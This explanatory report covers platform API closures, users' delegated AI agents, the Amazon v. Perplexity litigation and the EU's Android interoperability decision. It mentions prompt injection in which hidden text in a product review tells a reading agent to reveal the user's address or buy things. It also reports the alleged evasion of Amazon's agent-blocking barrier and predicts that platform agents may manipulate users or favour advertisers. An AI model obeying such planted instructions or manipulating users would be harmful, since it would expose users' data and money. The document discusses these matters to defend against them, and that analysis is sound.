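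Slack also closed one route and offered another. On 29 May 2025 it restricted commercial apps sold outside its own marketplace to 15 messages per request and one request per minute. Apps that a customer builds for itself kept a limit of 1,000 messages per request and at least 50 requests per minute, according to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025). To copy a million messages, the customer's own app needs about 20 minutes:

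1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 50) = 20 minutes

The outside app needs about 46 days:

1,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 66,667 minutes ≈ 46 days

Joining the marketplace doesn't solve the problem for a backup service, because Slack's guidelines list apps that export or back up messages as unsuitable. Zulip (2025), a competitor, quoted that rule and argued that Slack had also blocked customers' internal tools, but Slack's notice exempts those tools. New contract terms went further than the rate limit by prohibiting bulk export, lasting copies and use of the data in language models, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). CDO Magazine reported that Glean, which sells a search tool covering all of a company's software, could no longer keep a long-term index of Slack messages.

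Slack offers its Real-time Search API, which takes a question and returns relevant messages and files, in place of bulk copying. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* forbids apps to store or copy what they receive, and warns that results may vary when a question contains filters in ordinary language. The API's keyword search leaves out presentations and images. An app can use the API to find last week's budget decision, but it can't confirm that it has found every message about the budget.

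### How much warning people got

| Change | Notice | New price or limit | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2014–15 | One year | No access to friends' photos and similar data | Users' control |
| Facebook, 2018 | None for events and groups | Review of apps; many profile fields removed | Misuse of data |
| Twitter, 2012 | Six months from the new version's release | 100,000 users for a new client | Consistency, abuse |
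| Twitter, 2023 | One week, later about three months | $100 to $210,000 a month | Bots and scams |
| Reddit, 2023 | About 30 days | 24 cents per 1,000 calls | Cost, AI training |
| CrowdTangle, 2024 | Five months | Closed | A better tool for researchers |
| Slack, 2025 | None for new apps and installations | 15 messages a minute | Security of customers' data |
| X, 2026 (reopening) | Varied | $0.001 to $0.015 for most reads | Attracting small developers |
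| Reddit, 2026–27 | Six weeks for RSS, over five months for the API | Move to Reddit's platform or sign an agreement | Scraping and abuse |

Announced dates were unreliable, and changes could come later or earlier than planned. Twitter missed its own deadline. Slack first planned to apply its limits to existing installations in September 2025, then moved the date to March 2026, as an earlier version of its notice shows, and later dropped the plan. Instagram's closure came three months early, so a developer who had scheduled the work for June 2018 would have been too late.

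### Do platforms open while growing and close once established?

*The Second Wave of the API-first Economy*, an essay by a programmer who worked on public APIs in 2011, describes how companies opened their interfaces partly from idealism and partly because outside apps brought in users, then closed them over abuse, revenue, competition and privacy. Facebook, Twitter and Reddit all followed this pattern.

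People remember these cases because the platforms closed their APIs, so the cases can't show what share of APIs platforms withdraw. GitHub, which hosts software projects, tightened its limits but stayed fairly open, and so did the payments company Stripe. TikTok reached an enormous audience without ever offering much of an API. Twitter closed its API in 2023 because it was short of advertising revenue, and X, as it is now called, is reopening its API twenty years after Twitter launched. Salesforce, which owns Slack, opened its whole platform to outside agents in 2026, a year after it had narrowed access to Slack.

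Whether a platform withdraws an interface seems to depend less on the interface's age than on whether the outside software using it competes with what the platform sells. The best evidence is Twitter's 2012 chart, in which the company itself sorted developers this way. Apollo's users read Reddit without seeing Reddit's advertisements, and Glean's search competes with Slack's own AI search. GitHub and Stripe, by contrast, earn money from customers who want programs to use their services. SAP belongs with Twitter, Reddit and Slack because it sells its own agent and restricts other companies' agents.

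The platforms' reasons still have some merit. Facebook's worst failure was letting people give away their friends' data, and removing guest lists and group members' names addressed that directly. But Facebook went too far when it also stopped users from sharing their own work history with an app they trusted. Slack also has a good argument, because a copied index can keep showing private messages to someone after the company has removed them from the channel. But a narrower rule could have required apps to update or delete their copies.

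Reddit's case is mixed. Serving billions of calls costs money, but "multi-millions" is too vague to tell whether 24 cents covers the cost or greatly exceeds it. Reddit can fairly complain about AI companies training on its posts without paying, though the complaint is weaker when made on behalf of the volunteers who wrote them. This complaint justifies limits on bulk collection better than it justifies ending RSS for someone who follows one gardening forum. Huffman has also cited the user experience and the advertising business. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, found only two of the three explanations believable.

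### Did routes required by law survive?

Facebook, Twitter and Reddit all still let people download their own data when they closed their APIs. The GDPR required them to give European users a copy. This is only modest evidence that legal duties keep an access route open, because the companies might have kept personal downloads anyway, since they are cheap to run and help competitors very little.

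The portability APIs that gatekeepers run under the DMA are a better test, because they do help competitors. Meta and Google have extended theirs since 2024. X has no such duty, because the European Commission decided in October 2024 not to designate its social network as a gatekeeper. X may therefore charge for its API, although European users can still ask for a free copy of their data. However, the DMA's duties have applied only since March 2024, and several of the voluntary APIs lasted more than a decade before they closed.

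In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly because Meta was withdrawing CrowdTangle before the European elections without an adequate replacement. Meta closed the tool anyway. EU law gives certain researchers access to public data, but it did not oblige Meta to keep that product. Users with a right to data should likewise expect that the platform will sometimes change the button, file format or API through which they get it.

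Legislators can also narrow the right itself, as the Digital Omnibus might. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reopened its rule on access to bank data in 2025, less than a year after completing it. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) points out that American platforms outside banking have few duties to give access and can prohibit third-party software in their terms of service. Boulos works for a company that builds AI agents and wants a legal right of access for them.

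### What this means for agent-only interfaces

Given the history, platforms will probably restrict voluntary APIs when outside agents compete with their own. Slack's search interface, which answers questions and forbids copying, is the nearest precedent for what might replace them. It is not an agent-only interface, though, because it still returns the messages themselves and customers' own apps can still read channels in bulk.

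None of these companies closed its personal data export and sent users to an agent instead, so these cases offer little evidence about whether a platform would try that, particularly in the EU. Agents may even lead some companies to open up access. *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy* predicts that customers will choose banks and shops whose services their agents can use, and that companies facing competition will open APIs again. It expects much less from platforms that depend on advertising, and Reddit's plans for 2027 support that expectation.

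A platform agent can also change or disappear, and users may find this harder to notice than a change to a documented API, which usually has a version number and a changelog. A company can give its agent a new model, new instructions or access to fewer records while the chat window stays the same, and a user who gets a shorter answer in May than in April has no changelog to check.

### Keeping access to the data

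The first job is to find out why each route exists. Take the baker from the earlier example, who has a personal account and a business page on a gatekeeper's social network:

| Route | What obliges the platform to offer it | What the baker should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Download of the personal account | GDPR Articles 15 and 20 | The format may change, but the right remains |
| API for the page's visitor totals | DMA Article 6(10) | Access while the network remains designated |
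| API for reading other bakeries' posts | Nothing beyond the developer terms | Closure or a new price at any time |
| The platform agent's monthly summary | Nothing | Changes without an announcement |

The baker should then read the notice terms for the routes that depend on a contract. Slack's supplemental terms provide for "reasonable notice" of material changes, which could mean a week or six months. A large customer can ask for a fixed notice period. The Data Act gives cloud customers who leave a provider at least 30 days to retrieve their data after the switching period ends.

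Data should be exported on a schedule, not only after a warning, because Facebook gave some developers none. If the baker exports on the first of each month and a route closes on the 28th, nearly four weeks of records exist only on the platform. A GDPR request would recover most of those records for the personal account. Data that only a voluntary API supplied could be lost permanently, so it should be exported more often. A firm that uses an outside backup app needs to check that the platform's terms allow lasting copies, which Slack's no longer do.

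The owner should keep each export in its original form, with the date, the number of records and a copy of the field documentation. Keeping a few control records whose contents the owner knows also helps. If a profile lists a job and the next export leaves that field empty, the platform has probably closed the field. Without a control record, the empty values from Facebook would have looked like ordinary missing data.

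A second route to the data is useful only if it doesn't depend on the first. Apollo and another client, Reddit Is Fun, relied on the same API, and both announced that they would close at the end of June 2023, so neither could serve as a backup for the other. A downloaded archive and an API are more independent, and so are two services run by different companies. It is worth rehearsing the switch once a year by loading the latest export into another program and counting the records that arrive.

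When a notice comes, the owner should export everything that day and answer any request to register. Reddit plans to close its API first to apps whose developers have not registered or replied, and to the rest two months later.

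## Sending your own agent to the platform

When a platform closes an API, people can usually still sign in and read their accounts on screen. An agent they choose can read the same screens for them. Several groups of researchers think platforms should have to allow this. Amazon disagrees and has sued the AI company Perplexity over the practice.

### What a delegated agent can see

Some delegated agents use a *connector*, a link that the platform has approved. The agent calls an API with an access token, as the new shop did when it collected a customer's orders. Other agents work in a browser where the user has already signed in, reading pages and pressing buttons as the user would.

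Comet, a browser that Perplexity released in 2025, works in the second way. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) describes what happens when someone asks Comet's assistant to find a product on Amazon. The browser requests the page from Amazon and displays it, like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's, a fact that later decided an appeal.

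Unlike a data export, a delegated agent can read the account as it is now and act on what it reads. For example, an export shows that the user bought a kettle in May, while an agent can also check whether the kettle can still be returned, fill in the form and look for a cheaper one at another shop.

But the agent can read only what the platform displays. The shopping platform, for example, holds 12,000 records about one user, including 340 orders. If the order history lists ten orders per page, the agent can read them all in 34 pages. The user's page views and the label "likely to return goods" may not appear on any page, so the user would need to make an access request to get them.

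### Will agents open closed platforms?

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2026, first released in 2025), Marro and Torr argue that agents make connecting digital services cheap and almost impossible for platforms to prevent. Cost used to protect platforms because a developer had to write and maintain code for each connection, but a language model can now write that code. Platforms could also keep software out by not offering an API, but this is less effective once an agent can use the pages made for people.

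Marro and Torr call the result "universal interoperability", in which any two services can exchange data through an AI adapter even if neither offers an API. People could then use a new service alongside an old one without losing their data or contacts, which would make them less dependent on the old one.

Marro and Torr's main evidence that agents can use ordinary websites is WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The best agents completed 8.87% of its tasks in March 2023 and 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. These results are good evidence that agents can navigate a site, but weaker evidence that an agent sent to collect 340 orders will return with all of them. Marro and Torr also warn that agents can omit important fields without anyone noticing.

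A platform that cannot easily keep an agent out can still sue its maker or close the user's account, so "unavoidable" is also too strong. Some defences could corrupt the agent's results. AI Labyrinth, a Cloudflare tool, leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense, and it could do the same to a delegated agent that it mistook for a crawler.

The argument also assumes that people have a page to use. With an agent-only interface, they have only a chat box. A delegated agent can type into it, but gets the same answers as anyone else, under the same limits on messages and records. It would keep asking for longer than a person would and keep better notes, but it can't give the user access they don't already have.

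The argument for sending your own agent holds up fairly well for orders, messages and posts, because most platforms are unlikely to remove the pages that their own customers rely on. It is weakest for records that never had a page, such as a platform agent's memories. Marro and Torr see agents as a way to give people portability while regulators catch up, but for these records the regulators would have to act first.

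### The case against agents that platforms control

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) worry more about whom agents work for than about whether platforms let them in. They use "platform agent" more broadly than usual, to mean any agent that serves the interests of a platform company or a company trying to become one. Meta's assistant Muse would probably qualify under this definition even when a user sends it to shop on Amazon, where it is a delegated agent.

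They expect such agents to add to platforms' power. Today's recommendation systems work from statistical patterns and barely affect most individuals. An agent that knew its user like a close friend could influence that person much more. It could also favour the company's own products or those of advertisers, and users who had stopped comparing products for themselves would be less likely to notice. It could choose what people read and how to present it, or enforce the company's rules by refusing to carry out an action. After several years, leaving would mean giving up everything the agent had learned about the user.

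These predictions come from a position paper and are based on how platforms have behaved so far, not on tests of an existing agent. They still point to a problem for data access, because a user who asks a platform's agent what the platform knows about them is relying on an interested party for the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which would act only for the user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. They want public funding for open AI models and computing power, common safety standards, and rules against blocking agents from pages that people can use. Regulators might also require platforms to offer APIs to authorised agents.

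Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections to agent advocates. People may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal. Companies that sell agent advocates also need to make money and may later change sides. Kapoor and colleagues reply that there is a spectrum between platform agents and agent advocates, and that society should move as far towards advocates as it safely can.

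The hardest objection to answer is that companies change sides. Perplexity defends users' freedom to choose an agent, but it is also a business that receives screenshots of their accounts. Choosing its agent over Amazon's replaces one intermediary with another. The user gains mostly from being able to leave, which requires the agent's memories to be portable too.

### Three principles for access

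Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, turn this position into rules for platforms and agents. Kolt and Lazar are among the authors, and Boulos works for a company that builds agents, so the paper develops the earlier argument more than it independently confirms it. It proposes three principles:

- *Delegation*: someone who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised.
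- *Transparency*: platforms should disclose which agents they block or slow down and why, and agents should identify themselves and show that a user authorised them.
- *Proportional restriction*: a platform may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The restriction must help with that risk, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm.

A shop whose search page is overloaded by agent traffic could therefore limit how many searches each agent makes per minute. It could not ban agents if the limit solved the problem. Protecting its competitive position would not justify either measure.

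Platforms can already forbid customers to lend their accounts to friends, and they could argue that the same rule should apply to agents. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend who borrows an account gets something they might otherwise have paid for, while software gains nothing for itself. But the company behind the software can gain, since it may charge for the agent and could learn from the pages it reads. The paper says that an agent exceeds its authority if it also collects training data. That rule is sensible, but neither the user nor the platform can easily see what happens on the agent company's servers.

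The principles also depend on one another. If agents had to identify themselves but platforms could still refuse them for any reason, identification would mainly make agents easier to block.

### An economic model of the platform's veto

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may operate an account. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy use the holder's existing privileges. The user remains the account holder, can revoke the delegation at any time and cannot give the agent powers they lack.

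The EU's rights of access and portability do not settle whether a user may send an agent into an account. A platform can give a user a complete export of their data and still ban agents. An agent can also do tasks that require no export, such as returning a purchase.

In the model, a user sets up workflows, an agent maker adapts its product to the site, and a platform builds security. Each invests before knowing exactly how the others will behave, because the three cannot write a contract that covers every future change to a website or an agent. They then divide the gains by the *Shapley value*, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

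A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the platform's veto matters. Suppose automation is worth 90 when the user, the agent maker and the platform all cooperate, and nothing if either the user or the agent is missing. Without the platform's consent, the user and agent maker can still achieve 60 if the law protects delegation, but nothing if the platform can block the agent.

The agent maker joins last in a third of the possible orders and then adds the whole 90. In a sixth of them it joins second, straight after the user, and adds whatever those two can achieve without the platform's cooperation. Its share is therefore:

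With a platform veto: 90 ÷ 3 + 0 ÷ 6 = 30

With protected delegation: 90 ÷ 3 + 60 ÷ 6 = 40

An improvement might cost the agent maker 12 and make automation worth 30 more. If the platform has a veto, the agent maker would receive only 10 of the extra 30, so it would not invest, even though the improvement is worth far more than it costs. With protected delegation, the amount the pair can achieve without the platform's cooperation also rises by 30. The agent maker would then receive 15, so it would invest.

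Under an unconditional right, agent makers would spend too little on safety, because they bear only part of the harm if an agent leaks other people's messages or overloads a server. Zhang and Xu instead propose *certified delegation*, under which a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met standards for security, user authorisation and record-keeping. The platform could still exclude agents that failed to meet those standards.

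Their results depend on the setting. Protected delegation is most attractive in shopping, where an agent mainly saves time for its user. Platform control is easier to justify in private messaging, where an agent reads what other people wrote. Their simulations, which use illustrative values, support certification but do not estimate losses at Amazon or anywhere else.

The proposal also needs a certifier that can tell safe agents from unsafe ones and has no stake in the outcome. If platforms did the certifying, they would in effect regain their veto over users' agents.

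### The platforms' objections

Preventing fraud is a good reason to control automated access. Platforms look for unusual behaviour to detect stolen accounts, and automated use can make this method less reliable. Pattison and colleagues accept that an unidentified agent with a valid login looks just like a malicious bot. They want agents to carry verifiable credentials showing that a user authorised them. Platforms could then reasonably turn away agents without credentials, but fraud would no longer justify excluding agents that have them.

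Hostile text is harder to deal with. A product review might contain instructions for any agent that reads it to reveal the user's address or buy something. Marro and Torr suggest giving each agent a signed list of permitted actions, checking every action against it, and stopping the agent if it goes beyond the list. They acknowledge that making these checks fast enough, with few false alarms, is still a research problem. The risk from hostile text is the platforms' best argument against letting agents spend money unsupervised, but it is a weak reason to allow only the platform's agent, since that agent reads the same reviews.

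Some evidence supports the objection about server load. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. But much of the automated traffic that platforms complain about comes from programs collecting AI training data. On sites protected by Cloudflare, these programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-authorised agents in 2025. A limit on requests would deal with heavy use by either group, and Marro and Torr agree that agents should respect such limits and pay the same fees as other software.

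Agents also threaten advertising, since they may never load an ad or show it to anyone. Pattison and colleagues reply that people may already use ad blockers, and suggest that agents could make small payments for content instead. They think lost advertising may not justify a ban, but would allow restrictions based on cost. A struggling local newspaper could then restrict agents or charge them. Amazon would find it harder to use the same argument, because it also earns money when an agent buys something.

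In private messaging, the strongest objection concerns other people's privacy. Someone who messages a friend has not agreed to let an AI company receive a screenshot of the message. Zhang and Xu would require agents to collect only the data that a task needs. This would protect other people's messages when a user asks an agent to "find the address Anna sent me", but not when the user asks it to "summarise all my chats". A messaging service has good reason to set stricter rules than a shop, but it should apply them to its own agent too.

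### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute began before Comet's release, when Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity launched Comet anyway. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how its assistant identified itself.

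The dispute is mainly about the *user-agent string*, a short text that a browser sends to a website to identify its software. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the assistant was active. In a letter of 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. But the string would also have let Amazon block the assistant, so Perplexity could have lost its access by complying with half of the transparency principle.

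Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It said in its complaint that trespass was no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's threats "bullying". It also said that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon had launched its own AI agents that year.

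Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under California law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained.

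She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a case about a website that collected people's social media contacts in one place and sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held the site liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Under that reasoning, an agent company needs permission from both the user and the platform, and the platform can withdraw its permission by letter.

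The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. Smith, writing for the court, concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves count as entering one. The California claim failed for the same reason. The court did not decide whether the user's permission was enough.

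Smith was also concerned that, on Amazon's reading of the CFAA, prosecutors might have been able to charge ordinary shoppers with helping Perplexity break in. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts interpret any ambiguity against liability. The court also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

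Kieran McCarthy had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort", and he wrote in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) that the appeals court appeared to agree. But Smith limited the ruling to the CFAA's meaning of "access" and the facts before the court, and said that it set up no new legal regime for AI agents. The ruling might not cover an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts Amazon from there. *Power Ventures* also still stands, so the maker of such an agent could have the user's permission and still lose in court.

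Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the district court.

### From hacking law to contract law

Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon soon did so, blocking Muse from 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated terms "to which our customers have agreed".

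*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage, so it cannot see them. Both claims could be true, since an agent may be able to use a stored password without its model reading it. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, though some customers might prefer that.

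The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by its own servers. If that statement was about how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's.

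The court protected Perplexity by holding that the customer is the one who enters Amazon's site, but that reasoning may also put the customer in breach of Amazon's contract terms. Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access, so the most likely penalty is losing an account.

A platform could also sue for trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court used it to stop a crawler that made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a claim over mass emails because they had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers. One person's agent reading 34 pages would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

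### The AI AGENT Act

American competition law gives agent companies little help, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to aid their competitors. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission could act against a platform that advertises full access while secretly blocking agents, since that may deceive customers. They doubt that the commission could create a general right of access, because appeals courts struck down two of its major rules in 2025, so that right would have to come from Congress.

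Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of such legislation, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (AI AGENT Act), on 29 June 2026. Pattison and colleagues describe their own work as very close to it. Warner also sponsored the 2025 ACCESS Act, a bill on moving data and connecting services across platforms. A discussion draft invites comments before a senator introduces a bill, so it gives users and agent companies no rights and may change considerably. The EU is further ahead because it can already order gatekeepers to open some systems to rivals.

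### Connector, agent or formal request

| Route | Best use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Official connector | Regular transfers and tasks that the platform supports | It reaches only the data in the API, and the platform may withdraw it unless a law requires it |
| Delegated agent in the user's browser | Tasks that need current pages, such as returning an order | It sees only what the pages show, and the platform may block it or close the account |
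| Formal data request | A full copy, including inferences | It can take a month or more, produces a snapshot and cannot carry out tasks |

If a connector covers the data, it is usually the best choice, because the user can limit what the agent reads and cancel its access later. If none does, the user should check whether the platform's terms allow agents. If they do, it is sensible to start with a read-only task, keep unrelated private pages closed, and approve every purchase personally. If the platform blocks the agent, the user should stop using it there and complain to the platform or a regulator.

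Anyone who wants to know everything a platform holds about them should make a formal request, whichever agent they use. An agent can draft the request and track the deadline. It is best to send the request before trying an agent that the platform might object to, because proving one's identity is much easier while one can still log in. If the account is closed, the right of access continues for as long as the platform keeps the data.

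## Requiring platforms to give rival agents equal access

As long as a platform can ban outside agents in its terms of service, people who use those agents risk losing their accounts. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by requiring platforms to give outside agents the same functions that the platforms' own agents use. The EU already has such a rule for phones. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system or virtual assistant to give other companies free access to the hardware and software features available to its own services.

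This rule entitles rivals only to the access that the gatekeeper's own services have. If Google's assistant can read the calendar on a phone, a rival's assistant must be able to as well, but if Google's can't, the rule doesn't require Google to give rivals that access. Article 6(9), by contrast, entitles users to their data whether or not the gatekeeper's agent uses it.

### The Android decision

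On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must apply Article 6(7) to AI services on Android. About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and Google had kept many important features almost exclusively for its own assistant, Gemini. The decision covers 11 of them:

| Feature | What an outside agent can do with it | Personal data? | May Google require certification? |
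|---|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open on request and help with what the user is doing | Some, at that moment | No |
| Wake-word detection | Start when the user says its name, even with the screen off | Not in itself | No |
| Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps have stored on the phone | Yes | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and other signals to make unprompted suggestions | Yes | Yes |
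| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Yes | No |
| Structured integration with apps | Carry out set tasks in other apps, such as sending a message | Depends on the task | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in the background, as a person would | Yes, whatever the app displays | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Little or none | Yes |
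| Built-in AI models | Use models already installed on the phone | No | No |
| Other AI models | Install and run its own models on the phone | No | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No | No |

The access to app data covers only data that an app stores on the phone and that both the app and the user have chosen to share. Suppose a shopping app keeps a user's last 50 orders on the phone and 11,950 other records on the company's servers. An outside agent could find at most the 50 orders this way. With screen automation, it could also open the app and page through older orders, but it would not find a label such as "likely to return goods" unless the app displayed it.

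Google must open Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone to outside agents through structured integration. Other companies decide which tasks their apps offer. A shop could therefore offer none, but that would deny those tasks to Gemini too.

The Commission issued a second decision the same day, on sharing Google's search data with rival search engines. Providers of AI chatbots that offer search can also apply for access, and sharing starts in January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026)). Google must anonymise the data first, so this decision does not help people retrieve their own search history.

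### Eleven features or twelve

The Commission's draft of April 2026 listed 13 features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts 12 of them in the final decision, one more than the Commission does. Both counts leave out "proactive suggestions", which the draft had listed separately. The difference seems to come from "integration with first-party services", meaning access to Google's own apps. Wolters Kluwer counts it as a feature, while the Commission now includes those apps under structured integration:

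13 − 1 (proactive suggestions) = 12

12 − 1 (Google's apps, now part of structured integration) = 11

Little of substance seems to have disappeared. Outside agents will still be able to make unprompted suggestions, because the Commission describes these as a use of context-aware intelligence.

### Conditions and timetable

Google must provide all 11 features free of charge, including on Android phones made by other companies. Access must be as effective as Google's own, without needless settings or extra steps, and Google may not limit it to the user's default assistant. Google must also supply documentation, let developers test the features, and release any new function to outsiders as soon as its own services get it. Users decide which agents may use which features.

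The main dates are:

- 1 February 2027: Google publishes draft certification terms for consultation.
- 1 May 2027: Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications, each of which must receive an answer within four weeks.
- 1 August 2027: Google's deadline for providing the features, which are due in Android 18.
- 1 August 2028: Google's deadline for letting several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, which is due in Android 19.

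Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision, in case T-639/26 (Digital Policy Alert). The case does not suspend the decision, so the dates stand unless the court orders otherwise. The proceeding that led to the decision only specifies what a gatekeeper has to do, and the Commission can't impose fines in it. If Google ignored the measures, the Commission could open a separate case and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

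### Who certifies the rivals

Google may reserve five of the features for agents that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. Bologa (2026) points out in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door on Privacy* that the standards must be objective and non-discriminatory, and that Google's own services must meet them too. An agent's maker can apply to Google or to an approved independent certifier.

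Wolters Kluwer notes that these five features are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a competitor, because they let an agent see what the user is doing and act on it. Some of the conditions are vague. For example, an agent must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is much harder for a regulator to check than whether an API returns a certain field. Alphabet approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an agent if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

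In March 2025 the Commission was stricter with Apple, in a decision on opening iPhones to other companies' connected devices. It wrote that the choice of who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Wolters Kluwer sees a blatant contradiction between the two decisions and suggests that the Commission may consider AI agents riskier than connected devices. That view is reasonable, because an AI agent, unlike a pair of headphones, could empty someone's bank account. This risk justifies a certificate, but not giving Google so large a part in awarding it. Zhang and Xu's certified delegation would have the same weakness if platforms awarded the certificates.

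Google thinks it has been given too little control. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, two of its security executives, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), object that apps could obtain a certificate from an outside body "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". This objection is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's powers to approve certifiers, revoke certificates and suspend agents. The executives want Google to make the final decision on every agent, which would leave rivals dependent on a competitor's approval.

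### Are the security objections convincing?

Google's best objection concerns ambient data. An agent needs a certificate to change the screen's brightness but not to receive a continuous feed from the microphone, camera and screen. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn of "continuous, hidden background access" for unvetted apps. "Hidden" is an overstatement, because rivals must meet the same conditions on user consent and awareness as Google. But Bologa argues that people may understand why an assistant needs to listen and still be unable to judge whether it will keep the recordings secure. The Commission refused Google's request to restrict this feature, reasoning that rivals need only the access Google's services have. Google may ask again, and if it does, the Commission should probably agree, provided that independent certifiers can award the certificate.

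Google also objects to letting users waive certification for a particular agent on their own phone. The waiver limits Google's power over what people install, but a scammer could talk someone into using it. Google cites an estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year, which shows that fraud is common but not how much more the waiver would cause. A one-day delay before the waiver took effect might stop a scammer from rushing someone through it during a phone call. Google would have to show that the delay was necessary, because the decision also forbids needless friction.

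Hostile text is also a risk for Google's assistant, so every agent needs testing. Bologa proposes testing each one with a malicious calendar invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission that the user has revoked. These would be much better certification criteria than "adequately hardened" because testers can observe whether an agent forwards the data.

The testing company DEKRA, which Google quotes, sees a conflict with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law that aims to minimize devices' exposure to attack. Apple (2026) raised a similar conflict in its response to the draft. Apple has an interest in the outcome because it runs the other large phone system and has the same duty. The Commission answers that cybersecurity and privacy law still apply, and that Google may take measures to protect Android's integrity if they are strictly necessary and proportionate.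 This doesn't settle which measures are allowed for any one feature, and the General Court may now have to decide.

Civil society groups distrust security arguments from companies that gain by keeping rivals out. FSFE's *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle is Over Who Controls Trust* (2026), from a group that campaigns for free software, cites Microsoft's 2004 argument that disclosing how to connect to Windows would undermine its security. European authorities accepted the concern as legitimate but not as a blanket reason to refuse. The precedent is a good answer to a general claim that openness is dangerous. It is less helpful on microphone access, because the Microsoft dispute was about technical documentation and did not involve listening to users.

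Opening the phone to rival assistants could also improve privacy. Someone who distrusts Google's handling of data may prefer an assistant that does all its work on the device, but that assistant needs access to the calendar to be useful.

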